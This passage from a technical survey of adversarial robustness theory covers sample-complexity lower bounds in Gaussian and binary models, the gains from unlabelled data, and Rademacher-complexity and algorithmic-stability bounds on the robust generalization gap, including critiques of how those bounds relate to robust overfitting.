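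Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for ε up to 1/4, the sample mean has robust error of at most 1 percent once the number of training examples n reaches a constant times ε²√d. If ε is below d^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough. The constants in the proof are conservative. It requires σ to be at most d^(1/4)/32, and its bound at d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4 is 400 examples.

### Why no learner avoids the cost

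Another learner might need fewer examples than the sample mean, but the paper's main theorem limits how many fewer, whatever the learner's model or computing power.

Suppose again that the entries of θ come from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the posterior distribution of θ is a Gaussian centred on a vector m, which is n/(n + σ²) times the sample mean. Given the training data, a new positive example follows a Gaussian centred on m, and a new negative example follows one with the same covariance centred on −m. If no entry of m is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier is wrong half the time.

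The entries of m have standard deviation √(n/(n + σ²)). The expected robust error of any learner is therefore at least

½ · P( √(n/(n + σ²)) · maxⱼ |vⱼ| ≤ ε ),

where v₁, …, v_d are independent standard normal variables. Their maximum grows like √(2 log d). With σ proportional to d^(1/4), robust error stays at (1 − 1/d)/2 or more as long as n is at most a constant times ε²√d/log d. The upper and lower bounds thus differ by a factor of log d, apart from constants.

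This attacker computes one shift per class from the training data, without knowing the classifier, and the same shifts work against every classifier, including non-linear networks and the bagged votes of the previous section. The bound would also hold if, instead of an attack on individual inputs, the class means moved by up to ε between training and testing.

The bound is weak at moderate dimensions. For d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5, it gives almost nothing even for n = 1, so the table above describes one learner and does not rule out a better one. At d = 100 million and σ = 60, the bound guarantees at least 49.7 percent robust error with 21 examples, which is still far fewer than the 740 that the sample mean needs.

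Schmidt and colleagues also point out that the bound may not apply to real images if the noise is smaller than the model assumes or if the learner has prior knowledge about θ. A convolutional network's architecture provides some of this knowledge.

### Binary inputs and a threshold

The paper's second model shows that the number of extra examples robustness requires depends on the type of data. Each coordinate xⱼ is now +1 or −1 and equals yθⱼ with probability 1/2 + τ, where θ is an unknown vector of signs. One example again suffices for 1 percent clean error if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4).

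With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.125, each coordinate is correct 62.5 percent of the time. The weights w = yx from one example give an average clean margin of 625 with a standard deviation of about 97. Since ‖w‖₁ = 10,000, an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the margin by 1,000 and fools the classifier on almost every input. The ideal linear classifier, with weights θ, has an average margin of 2,500 and easily withstands the same attack. Schmidt and colleagues prove that any linear learner needs on the order of ε²d/log d examples on this distribution. The relevant ε for linear classifiers is about τ, so the bound is again about √d up to the logarithm. For ε above 3τ, every linear classifier has robust error of at least 1/6, however much data there is.

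A non-linear step removes the problem by replacing each coordinate of the attacked input with its sign before the linear classifier is applied. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of +1 or −1, so this step restores the original input exactly. Robust error then equals clean error for every ε < 1, and one example is enough.

MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, consists mostly of nearly black or nearly white pixels. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds, the network needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, thresholds made no significant difference. The group also trained networks on subsets of SVHN of different sizes, and clean accuracy levelled off on much smaller subsets than robust accuracy did. These experiments are consistent with the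 two models, but they do not show that either one describes photographs.

### The attack as a loss of signal

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) generalizes the original analysis to any noise covariance, any distance between the classes, and any closed, convex and symmetric perturbation set, including all ℓp balls with p ≥ 1.

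In effect, the attacker moves the two class means towards each other. When the noise is the same in every coordinate, the best ℓ∞ attack moves each entry of the mean μ towards zero by ε, stopping at zero, which gives a new mean μ′. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal showed in 2019, in a result that Dan and colleagues restate, that the lowest possible robust error equals the lowest possible clean error for classes centred on μ′ and −μ′.

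Two distributions can therefore be equally easy to classify without an attacker, yet one can be much harder than the other under attack. Let d = 10,000, σ = 1 and ε = 0.06. The best clean error is about one in a billion both when every entry of μ is 0.06 and when μ has one entry of 6 and zeros elsewhere. In the first case, the attack erases the whole signal, and no classifier has robust error below 50 percent. In the second, the attack only reduces the 6 to 5.94, and robust error can still be about one in a billion.

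Let r be twice the length of μ′, measured in units of the noise. Dan and colleagues prove that their estimator's robust error exceeds the lowest possible by at most the order of

e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n,

and that no estimator improves on this over all distributions with the same r, except in lower-order terms. Ordinary classification has the same rate, with μ in place of μ′. For unit noise the attack thus multiplies the excess error by about exp((‖μ‖² − ‖μ′‖²)/2). Under an ℓ2 attack with ‖μ‖ = 6, that factor is 1.8 at ε = 0.1 and about 245 at ε = 1.

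They also found that the sample mean can remain worse than the best robust classifier even with unlimited data. In one of their simulations with 50 coordinates and ε = 0.1, the first entry of μ is 1.1 and the others are 0.1. The attacker can erase the 49 small entries, so the best classifier ignores them and has 15.9 percent robust error. The sample mean still gives them weight, and its robust error levels off at 19.9 percent. The estimator of Dan and colleagues avoids this by shrinking the estimated mean as the attacker would. However, it inverts an estimated covariance matrix, which requires more examples than coordinates, so its guarantee does not cover the very small samples that Schmidt and colleagues studied.

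### Paying the extra cost in unlabelled data

A robust classifier must be stable around typical inputs, and it may be possible to locate those inputs without labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) formalized and proved this idea for the two-Gaussian model in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They set the noise so that n₀ labelled examples give a clean error of at most 1/3. With labelled data alone, every learner needs at least on the order of ε²√(d·n₀)/log d examples for non-trivial robustness.

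Their method, self-training, computes the sample mean of the n₀ labelled examples, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled inputs, and then computes a new mean from those inputs and predicted labels. With 288ε²√(d·n₀) unlabelled inputs, expected robust error is at most 0.1 percent, provided d is large enough relative to n₀. Wrong labels weaken the component of the new mean along θ but don't cancel it, because most of the labels are right, and the noise averages out as the number of inputs grows. In the example with d = 10,000, the classifier built from one labelled input predicts 99.7 percent of labels correctly, so further unlabelled inputs are nearly as useful as labelled ones.

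The method needs more unlabelled inputs when some of them are irrelevant. If half come from the two classes and the rest are pure noise, it needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total.

Two other papers from the same year reached similar conclusions. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) shows that, in a simple statistical model, learning from unlabelled data takes the same number of examples as fully supervised learning, up to constant factors. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows for a Gaussian mixture that unlabelled data can make robust generalization almost as easy as ordinary generalization. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the approach to inputs from a different distribution and describes settings where these help more than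 inputs from the original distribution.

Experiments on images supported the prediction. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and raised robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 to 62.5 percent, compared with 55.4 percent for TRADES. On SVHN, using the true labels of 531,000 extra images instead of guessed ones added at most one percentage point. Later work obtained extra training images from generative models.

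### When more data makes things worse

Two papers that seem to point the other way measure clean test loss, not robust test error. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) defines the "gap" as the difference in clean test loss between a robustly trained model and an ordinary one. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies the robust model's clean test loss on its own. Both use Gaussian classes, linear classifiers with every weight between −W and W, and the loss −y⟨w, x⟩.

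With this loss, each coordinate is a separate problem. Let u be the average of y·xⱼ over the training set. Ordinary training sets the weight to W or −W, matching the sign of u. Robust training does the same if |u| > ε and otherwise sets the weight to zero, because the attacker could more than cancel any gain. When ε is smaller than the true mean, ordinary training benefits from additional data sooner, so the gap first widens and then closes. For a mean of 1, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the gap widens until the training set has about 124 examples. When ε is larger than the mean, the robust weight tends to zero as data is added, and the gap keeps growing. Chen and colleagues prove both patterns and a similar result for binary inputs.

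Min and colleagues also claim that, for ε slightly below the mean, clean loss falls, rises and falls again as data accumulates, but their proof does not support this. It uses a formula from the earlier paper that gives a coordinate with |u| < ε the weight W with the sign opposite to u. For u = 0.5 and ε = 1, that weight has a robust training loss of 1.5W, while a weight of zero has a loss of zero. With the correct minimizer, clean loss falls with every added example whenever ε is below all the means, so the intermediate rise disappears. The eventual rise for larger ε and the two patterns in the gap remain, although the gap's limit for large ε is half the stated value. Min and colleagues did see a temporary rise in simulations that counted errors on one-dimensional data with a mean of 1, for ε between 0.7 and 1.

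They also prove a result for classification error itself. Their points lie in columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative one at −μ. If ε > 2μ, protecting an observed positive point pushes the decision boundary below the negative point in the same column, so the classifier gets the negative point wrong. Each new column in the training set can add such a mistake, and expected clean error rises with every additional example. But the perturbation boxes of the two classes overlap once ε exceeds μ, so no classifier could be robust on both points. The same is true of the Gaussian model when ε exceeds every mean. Both proofs of lasting harm therefore concern cases where robustness is unattainable, which does not seem to be the situation on CIFAR-10. With unequal means, though, some lasting harm can occur in the Gaussian model even where robustness is attainable. If the means are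 1 and 0.1, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a robust error of about 2 percent. Robust training still drives the weight on the second coordinate to zero as data accumulates. The classifier loses that coordinate's signal, and clean loss eventually rises, though only slightly.

### Why this agrees with the distribution-free bounds

Hanneke and Shaeiri call their result striking because Schmidt and colleagues had found that robustness can require more data. Linear classifiers are the clearest example of why the two results are compatible. Order d examples suffice for learning a linear classifier on any distribution, and Schmidt and colleagues had left open whether they also suffice under attack. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* that they do.

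For an ℓ∞ attack their proof goes as follows. Let the classifier predict the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ − b, scaled so that ‖w‖₁ = 1. It is robustly correct on (xᵢ, yᵢ) exactly when mᵢ = yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − b) exceeds ε. For k fixed examples, the vectors (m₁, …, m_k) lie in a linear space of dimension at most d + 1. If k > d + 1, some non-zero vector v is perpendicular to this space, and one can choose its sign so that its entries sum to zero or more. Then

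Σᵢ vᵢ(mᵢ − ε) = −ε Σᵢ vᵢ ≤ 0

for every classifier. One that was robustly correct exactly where vᵢ > 0 would make the sum positive, so no classifier has that pattern of errors. The sets of robust errors therefore have VC dimension at most d + 1, the same as without an attacker. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) derives from this that order (d + log(1/β))/η² examples bring the robust training error of every linear classifier within η of its true robust error, with probability at least 1 − β.

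In the worst case, learning is hard even without an attacker. One example has d inputs, each far out along its own axis, with labels chosen by coin tosses. Each possible labelling has a linear classifier that fits it robustly, but the label of one input gives no information about the others. After d/2 examples, at least half of the inputs are still unseen, and any learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its average clean error is at least 25 percent.

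In the two-Gaussian model, by contrast, every example carries information about the whole of θ. At d = 100 million, σ = 60 and ε = 0.5, the sample mean achieves low clean error with one example and low robust error with about 740, while the worst-case rate is of order 100 million for both tasks. The lower bound of order √d/log d also applies to bagging, but it doesn't conflict with the guarantee for bagging, which only begins at order d examples.

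These results concern how many examples are needed, not how much computation. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) cites earlier proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, some efficiently learnable tasks become computationally hard when an attacker is present.

The two-Gaussian model is probably the better guide for CIFAR-10, since networks reach low clean error on that dataset with far fewer images than the worst-case bounds would require. The model offers a reason why 50,000 images might be enough for accuracy but too few for robustness. It does not explain why robust test error rises during training, because the training set stays the same and a lower bound that holds for every learner applies equally to the checkpoints before and after the rise.

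## Upper bounds on the robust generalization gap

An upper bound limits how far robust test error can exceed robust training error. Some bounds depend on the size of the class of classifiers, which for networks usually means the size of the weights. Others depend on the training algorithm and how long it runs, and several papers have offered these bounds as an explanation for the decline in robust test accuracy. An upper bound alone doesn't establish this explanation, because the bound can rise while the gap stays the same.

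### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. Toss a fair coin for each of n training examples to get signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1. The complexity of a class H is the best average agreement with these signs that any member achieves, averaged over the coin tosses:

Rad(H) = E sup over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ, yᵢ).

Complexity is 0 for a class with a single function and 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the training inputs.

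For the robust gap, the functions in H are robust losses, so h(x, y) is the largest loss within the perturbation box around x. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − β every classifier in the class satisfies

robust test loss ≤ robust training loss + 2·Rad(H) + 3√(log(2/β)/(2n)).

With 50,000 examples and β = 0.05, the last term is only 0.018, so the usefulness of the bound depends on Rad(H). Khim and Loh and, independently, Yin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018. The inequality holds for all classifiers in the class at once, including every checkpoint of a training run. But this means the worst classifier in the class determines the bound, even if training never produces a classifier close to it.

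### The linear case

Take linear classifiers whose weights satisfy ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, where p = 2 limits the Euclidean length and p = 1 the sum of absolute values. Under an ℓ∞ attack the robust margin is y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁. Let the loss be 1 for margins up to zero and fall linearly to 0 at a margin of γ. The complexity of the losses is then at most 1/γ times the complexity of the margins, which is

(1/n) E sup over w of [ ⟨w, u⟩ − εs‖w‖₁ ], with u = Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and s = Σᵢ σᵢ.

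The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the two parts can be treated separately. The first is the complexity without an attacker. In the second, the best choice is w = 0 when s is positive, and when s is negative it is the w with the largest ℓ1 norm in the class, W·d^(1−1/p). The sum of n coin tosses has typical size √n and is negative half the time, so the attack adds at most

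εW·d^(1−1/p) / (2√n).

Yin and colleagues proved this without the factor of 1/2. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, sharpened it and showed that the complexity is also at least the added term divided by √2. Their lower bound relies on the signs σ and −σ being equally likely, so the attack term appears with a plus as often as with a minus, and averaging the two versions cancels the ⟨w, u⟩ part. Cancelling the attack term instead shows that the complexity is at least its value without an attacker.

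The added term contains a factor of √d for p = 2 but does not depend on d for p = 1, because the worst-case attack reduces the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, which the ℓ1 constraint limits directly. In Yin and colleagues' bound for K classes, with ten classes, γ = W and the dimensions of CIFAR-10, the attack term is 0.49 under an ℓ2 constraint and 0.009 under an ℓ1 constraint. But an ℓ1 constraint with the same W is much stricter. To include the vectors with d equal entries that the ℓ2 constraint allows, W must be √d times larger, which brings back the factor of √d. The ℓ1 constraint therefore helps when a few coordinates are enough to classify well.

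Awasthi and colleagues cover attacks in any ℓr norm. When the weights are bounded in ℓp norm, the exponent of d is 1 − 1/r − 1/p, or zero if that is negative. For weights bounded in ℓ2 norm, this gives a factor of √d under an ℓ∞ attack and an exponent of zero under an ℓ2 attack.

Yin and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST with linear classifiers and 1,000 training images. A stronger ℓ1 penalty reduced the robust gap, as it also did for a four-layer network trained on the full dataset. To vary the dimension, they replaced each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2, which preserves the image's Euclidean length, and the gap grew. For a linear classifier, this change is equivalent to doubling ε, because the four new weights must sum to twice the old one to give the same score, which doubles the ℓ1 norm. The experiment therefore confirms that an attack of fixed ε is stronger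 in higher dimensions, but it does not isolate any further effect of dimension.

The linear bound is loose in the two-Gaussian model of the previous section. Let d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.25, with normally distributed entries of θ, as before. The ideal weight vector of length 1 has a clean margin of about 100, give or take 6. Its entries have an average size of about 0.008, so its ℓ1 norm is about 80 and the attack reduces the margin by about 20. The robust margin is therefore about 80, and nearly every example exceeds γ = 60. The inputs have length about 608 and the attack contributes another 12.5 to the bound, so the bound on the gap is roughly (2/60)·(608 + 12.5)/√n, or 20.7/√n. Reducing this to 10 percent takes about 43,000 examples, whereas the sample mean had 0.6 percent robust error after five. The bound has the right order in d, since the number of examples it requires grows like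 σ², and so like √d. However, it requires almost as many examples for clean error, for which one is enough.

The attack contributes only 2 percent of that bound, and its share is similarly small for photographs. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 28, and at ε = 8/255 the attack adds 0.87. The attack term and the length of the image both grow like √d, so a higher dimension does not by itself increase the attack's share.

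### Deep networks

Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the complexity of ReLU networks of any depth. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the product of the spectral norms is at most r, the complexity of the robust margins is at least a constant times

r·( B/√n + ε√(d/n) ),

where B is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs. This lower bound concerns the class as a whole, so it implies that some network with such weights can have a large gap between training and test, and it leaves open whether training finds one.

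Upper bounds were harder to obtain. The usual proofs work through a network layer by layer and treat the inputs to each layer as fixed once the earlier layers are fixed. Under attack, these inputs are not fixed, because the worst perturbation of a training example depends on all the layers. Early papers avoided this difficulty by replacing the robust loss with a surrogate that has no inner maximization. Yin and colleagues used a convex relaxation for networks with one hidden layer and obtained a bound with no explicit dependence on dimension when the first layer has a bounded ℓ1 norm. Their surrogate is never smaller than the robust error, so the theorem gives an upper bound on robust test error. But that bound depends on the surrogate error on the training set, which may be much larger than the robust training error, so the theorem does not bound the robust generalization gap.

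Awasthi and colleagues bounded the complexity of the robust loss itself for networks with one hidden layer. Compared with the linear case, their bound has an additional factor of about √(3.6·d·m) for m hidden neurons. For CIFAR-10 and 100 neurons, this factor is about 1,050. The bound shrinks as 1/√n in the number of examples n, so offsetting the factor would take about a million times as many examples. They also give a bound that replaces this factor with data-dependent quantities, but it covers ℓr attacks only for 1 < r < ∞, which excludes ℓ∞.

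The first bound for deep networks came from Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*. The main step compares two networks with similar weights. Let h and h′ be their losses near one training example, and let z and z′ be the respective worst perturbed inputs. If h(z) is the larger of the two maxima, then

h(z) − h′(z′) ≤ h(z) − h′(z),

because z′ is the worst input for h′ and so h′(z) cannot exceed h′(z′). The difference between two robust losses is thus at most the difference between two ordinary losses at one shared input. This lets the proof approximate the whole class by a finite set of networks, even though no formula for the worst input exists. For a network with l layers, the resulting bound is of order

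(B + ε)·h·√(l·log l)·M₁⋯M_l / √n,

where B here limits the size of the inputs, h is the largest layer size, counting the input as a layer, and Mⱼ limits the Frobenius norm of layer j, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, removed the factor h. Their proof approximates each layer by a finite set of matrices that works for every possible perturbed input at once, so it no longer matters which one the attacker picks. For ReLU networks with L layers and a robust margin of γ on the training examples, the bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

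(B + √d·ε)·s₁⋯s_L / (γ√n) · ( Σᵢ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where B is now the largest Euclidean length of an input, sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i and aᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The expression is for ℓ∞ attacks. With ε = 0 it becomes a bound that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved for ordinary training in 2017, and Xiao and colleagues regard that one as the best of its kind.

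The bound is still far too large to provide a guarantee. With ten layers of spectral norm 2, γ = 1, inputs of length 28 and 50,000 examples, the expression is above 4,000, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Only the relative sizes of such bounds can be informative, for instance if networks with a larger bound also have a larger gap. In experiments accompanying the 2022 bound, Xiao and colleagues found that the weight norm and the robust gap are positively correlated.

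The weight norm cannot explain why a network has a much larger robust gap than clean gap, because the weights are the same in both cases. In the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, the final robust test error of 51.4 percent was nearly four times the clean test error, and both training errors were probably close to zero. The attack raises B + √d·ε by only about 6 percent, so within the 2024 bound the difference has to come from γ, since training examples have smaller margins under attack. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the complexity of ordinary and robust generalization is nearly identical. The bound does not explain why a network can reach large margins on clean images but only small ones on perturbed images, because that depends on the data and the training algorithm, and neither appears in the bound.

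These bounds do not contradict the earlier example in which a RERM fails however much data it has. The classifiers in that example make errors at isolated points, and a network with bounded weights cannot make such an error next to a point that it classifies with a sizeable margin.

### Label noise and the law of robustness

The lower bound on the gap by More and colleagues, for the squared loss and ℓ2 attacks, has a short proof. As before, σ² is the variance of the label noise, R̂₀ the clean training loss, L the most that the predictor's output can change per unit of Euclidean distance (its Lipschitz constant) and ρ the attack radius. On a training example, the attacker can increase the absolute error by at most Lρ. Squaring and averaging over the training set gives a robust training loss of at most (√R̂₀ + Lρ)². On new data, no predictor can have an expected loss below σ², with or without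 an attacker. Subtracting gives

robust gap ≥ σ² − (√R̂₀ + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.25, R̂₀ = 0 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. At Lρ = 0.3 the bound falls to 0.16, and from Lρ = 0.5 onwards it is no longer positive. The bound is largest, at 0.25, when there is no attacker, because it comes from memorized label noise. But in experiments, robust overfitting is worse at larger radii. An ℓ∞ box of radius ε fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d, so the result carries over to ℓ∞ with ρ = ε√d. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, ρ is 1.74, and with the same σ² the bound is positive only if L is below 0.29.

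Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, proved in 2021, states that for a broad family of high-dimensional distributions, fitting n noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant L of order 1 takes at least on the order of n·d parameters, where d is the input dimension. Fitting the labels alone takes far fewer. For CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million, several times the size of a typical Wide ResNet, although the theorem's assumptions about the distribution may not hold for photographs. A network with too few parameters must have a larger L to fit the labels, which weakens the lower bound of More and colleagues. The law limits how smooth a fitted function can be on its training data, but it does not bound the difference between robust training error and robust test error.

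Bubeck and Sellke had called the link between their law and robust generalization an open problem, and More and colleagues approach it through Rademacher complexity. The robust squared loss at x depends only on the predictor's highest and lowest values within the ball around x. If the predictor is L-Lipschitz, both of these values are also L-Lipschitz as functions of x. For the class of all L-Lipschitz functions, the complexity of the robust losses is therefore at most twice that of the clean losses. Together with the lower bound on the gap, this implies that L must grow at least like n^(1/d), the same rate that Wu, Huang and Zhang had proved for ordinary interpolation of data from any bounded distribution.

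That rate is of little use for images. For CIFAR-10, where n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.004. More and colleagues also give a refined version for predictors with small robust loss, in which the bound on L does depend on ρ. It applies only if the clean training loss is more than 2C·n^(−1/d) below σ², where C is an unspecified constant that depends on d. Since σ² is at most 1 in their setting, CIFAR-10 cannot meet this condition unless C is about one half or less.

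### Algorithmic stability

Stability bounds take the training algorithm into account. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant κ if, for any two training sets that differ in a single example, the expected loss of the two resulting models differs by at most κ on every possible input. The expected gap between test and training loss is then at most κ, because replacing training example i with a fresh one and retraining effectively turns example i into a test example, and stability limits the resulting change in its expected loss to κ.

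Hardt, Recht and Singer applied this to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in 2016. Suppose that the loss is convex in the weights, that it changes by at most L per unit of distance in weight space, and that it is smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most L_θ per unit. Two runs start from the same weights and pick example indices in the same order, with step sizes αₜ of at most 1/L_θ.

- With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both training sets contain. For a smooth convex loss, such a step never moves the two runs further apart.
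- With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. Each run moves by at most αₜL, so the distance grows by at most 2αₜL.

After T steps, the expected distance is at most (2L/n)·Σαₜ, and the gap is at most L times that. The bound grows with training time, but slowly for large n.

Maximizing over perturbations can make the loss nonsmooth even when the original loss is smooth. For example, with a single weight w, the loss −ywx becomes −ywx + ε|w| under attack. Its gradient is −yx + ε for positive w and −yx − ε for negative w, so it jumps by 2ε at zero, where the worst perturbation switches from one end of its interval to the other. Suppose two runs at w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 each take a gradient step of size 0.1 on the same example, with ε = 0.1. The −yx term moves both runs equally, so without an attack the distance between them would stay at 0.002. The ε term moves the first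 run down by 0.01 and the second up by 0.01, which increases the distance to 0.018.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, limit the size of such jumps. Assume that moving the input by one unit, measured in the norm of the attack, changes the gradient with respect to the weights by at most L_z. Two sets of weights may have different worst inputs, but both inputs lie within ε of the original and so within 2ε of each other. The gradient of the robust loss therefore changes by at most

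L_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + η, with η = 2L_zε.

In the example with one weight, L_z = 1 and the jump is exactly η. A step on a shared example can now increase the distance between the runs by αₜη. Since almost every step uses a shared example, this contribution does not carry the factor 1/n, and for a convex loss the expected gap is at most

L·(η + 2L/n)·Σαₜ.

With L = L_z = 1, ε = 8/255 and 50,000 examples, η is 0.063 and 2L/n is 0.00004, so the attack makes the bound about 1,600 times larger. At a step size of 0.01 and one example per step, the bound reaches 1 after about 1,600 steps, or 3 percent of the first pass through the data. Without an attack, it reaches 1 after 50 passes. L_z = 1 is optimistic for ℓ∞, since a linear model with loss −y⟨w, x⟩ has L_z = √d, which is about 55 on CIFAR-10.

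Xiao and colleagues combine this with a standard bound on how far SGD is from the minimum of the training loss. For a fixed step size α, and with D for the distance from the initial weights to the best ones, the test loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most

LηTα + 2L²Tα/n + D²/(Tα) + L²α.

The third term falls as T grows and the first two rise, so the sum is smallest at T = D/(α√(Lη + 2L²/n)). With the constants above, D = 1 and α = 0.01, this is about 400 steps. They suggest that the rise after this minimum may explain robust overfitting, and they interpret the minimum as a reason to stop early. They also show that averaging the weights over the run halves the bound on the gap.

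### Does the bound explain the decline?

This upper bound resembles the learning curves of 2020, but robust test error can lie anywhere below it. If all training and test examples were copies of one image, the gap would be zero at every step, but the bound would still grow just as fast.

The term that does not shrink with n is a further reason for doubt, because for a fixed number of steps and enough data it must come from the method of proof. T steps keep the weights within L·Σαₜ of where they started, and for weights in a bounded region the gap shrinks to zero as n grows, as the Rademacher bounds illustrate. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* that the bound suggests robust test error grows with T even for an infinite training set. With unlimited data, however, SGD never sees an example twice, so each step in effect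 uses a fresh test example, and training error equals test error. At 50,000 examples the term could still reflect a real effect, but the theorem does not show that it does.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, and they conclude from the upper and lower bounds that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between ε√T and εT. However, the lower bound is on the distance between final weights, not on test accuracy. For some convex loss with gradient jumps of size η and some pair of training sets that differ in one example, this distance is at least on the order of ηα√T + LαT/n.

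The construction, adapted from work by Bassily and colleagues on non-smooth losses, has only two examples. The first has the loss η·max(0, θ₁ − v, …, θ_T − v) with a tiny v. The second has a linear loss, and a step on it raises every coordinate slightly. A run trained only on the first example stays at zero. If the second example occurs once in the training set, the coordinates rise above v, and each later step on the first example lowers a different coordinate by αη. After T such steps, the two runs are about αη√T apart.

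Yet the generalization gap in this construction is small when n is large. Let q be the true frequency of the second example and q̂ its frequency in the training set. The gap is (q − q̂) times the difference between the two losses. Typically |q − q̂| is at most 1/(2√n), and for a fixed T the difference between the losses does not grow with n. So as n increases, the gap goes to zero while the weights stay αη√T apart. A lower bound on the distance between weights therefore does not imply a lower bound on the gap. The construction also uses an abstract loss rather than the robust loss of a network.

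The same paper's experiments are more informative than the lower bound. Xiao and colleagues trained a residual network with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, at ℓ∞ radii from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. This is consistent with a term proportional to ε, but it does not show that non-smoothness is the cause, since any explanation in which fitting stronger attacks requires more memorization would predict the same result.

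### Other assumptions

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2021) assumed that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, so that it curves down from a single peak near each example. The worst perturbation then changes gradually with the weights, which makes the robust loss smooth, so the bound of Hardt and colleagues applies without an extra term. The assumption fails even for a linear classifier, whose margin is linear in the perturbation and whose worst perturbation is a corner of the box.

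Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) treated the robust loss as an arbitrary non-smooth convex function, using the results of Bassily and colleagues. Their extra term is of order L²α√T and does not depend on ε. Xiao and colleagues object that it stays large as ε goes to zero, where adversarial training becomes ordinary training. Apart from constants, however, L²α√T is smaller than LηαT once T exceeds (L/η)², which is about 250 steps in the example above. Where both bounds apply, the one that grows linearly in T is therefore weaker late in training, when the decline occurs.

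Without convexity, a step on a shared example can also multiply the distance between two runs by up to 1 + αₜL_θ. Xiao and colleagues limit this growth by assuming a bounded loss and step sizes of at most 1/(L_θ t), which shrink much faster than those used in the experiments. If the robust loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, the bound levels off at Lη/μ + 2L²/(μn) and no longer predicts a decline.

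Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, derive a similar bound for networks trained with cross-entropy loss. They assume that the network's outputs change by at most L_θ per unit of weight, that the gradients of those outputs change by at most β_θ per unit of weight and by at most β per unit of input, and that step sizes shrink like 1/t. For large n, their bound grows with each step by about

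2L_θ·(4βε + 2L_θ) / (2β_θ + L_θ²).

This is still positive at ε = 0, so the bound has the same kind of persistent term for ordinary training. With all three constants equal to 1, an attack of radius 8/255 raises it by only 6 percent. A term that hardly depends on the attack cannot explain a problem that ordinary training rarely has, although Zhang and colleagues repeat the view that the persistent term contributes to robust overfitting. They did measure larger generalization errors for adversarial training than for methods that train on random perturbations.

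| Analysis | Assumptions about the loss | What remains of the bound as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Farnia and Ozdaglar | convex in the weights, strongly concave in the perturbation | nothing |
| Xing and colleagues | convex in the weights | order L²α√T |
| Xiao and colleagues, convex | convex in the weights, smooth before the attack | LηαT |
| Xiao and colleagues, non-convex | bounded, smooth before the attack, steps at most 1/(L_θt) | LηT/L_θ |
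| Xiao and colleagues, strongly convex | strongly convex in the weights, smooth before the attack | Lη/μ |
| Zhang and colleagues | smooth network, steps shrinking like 1/t | order T, even at ε = 0 |

### An algorithm without the extra term

The 2024 paper on uniformly stable algorithms changes the training procedure so that the persistent term disappears from the bound. It introduces a second set of weights u and minimizes

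robust training loss(w) + (p/2)·‖w − u‖²

over both w and u. At the minimum w equals u, so the best solutions are the same as before. For a fixed u and a convex loss, the quadratic term makes the problem strongly convex, and replacing one training example then moves the best w by at most 2L/(pn), however jagged the robust loss is. The minimum over w, as a function of u, is smooth, so gradient descent on u is stable as well. The algorithm alternates between several SGD steps on w and one step that moves u part of the way towards w.

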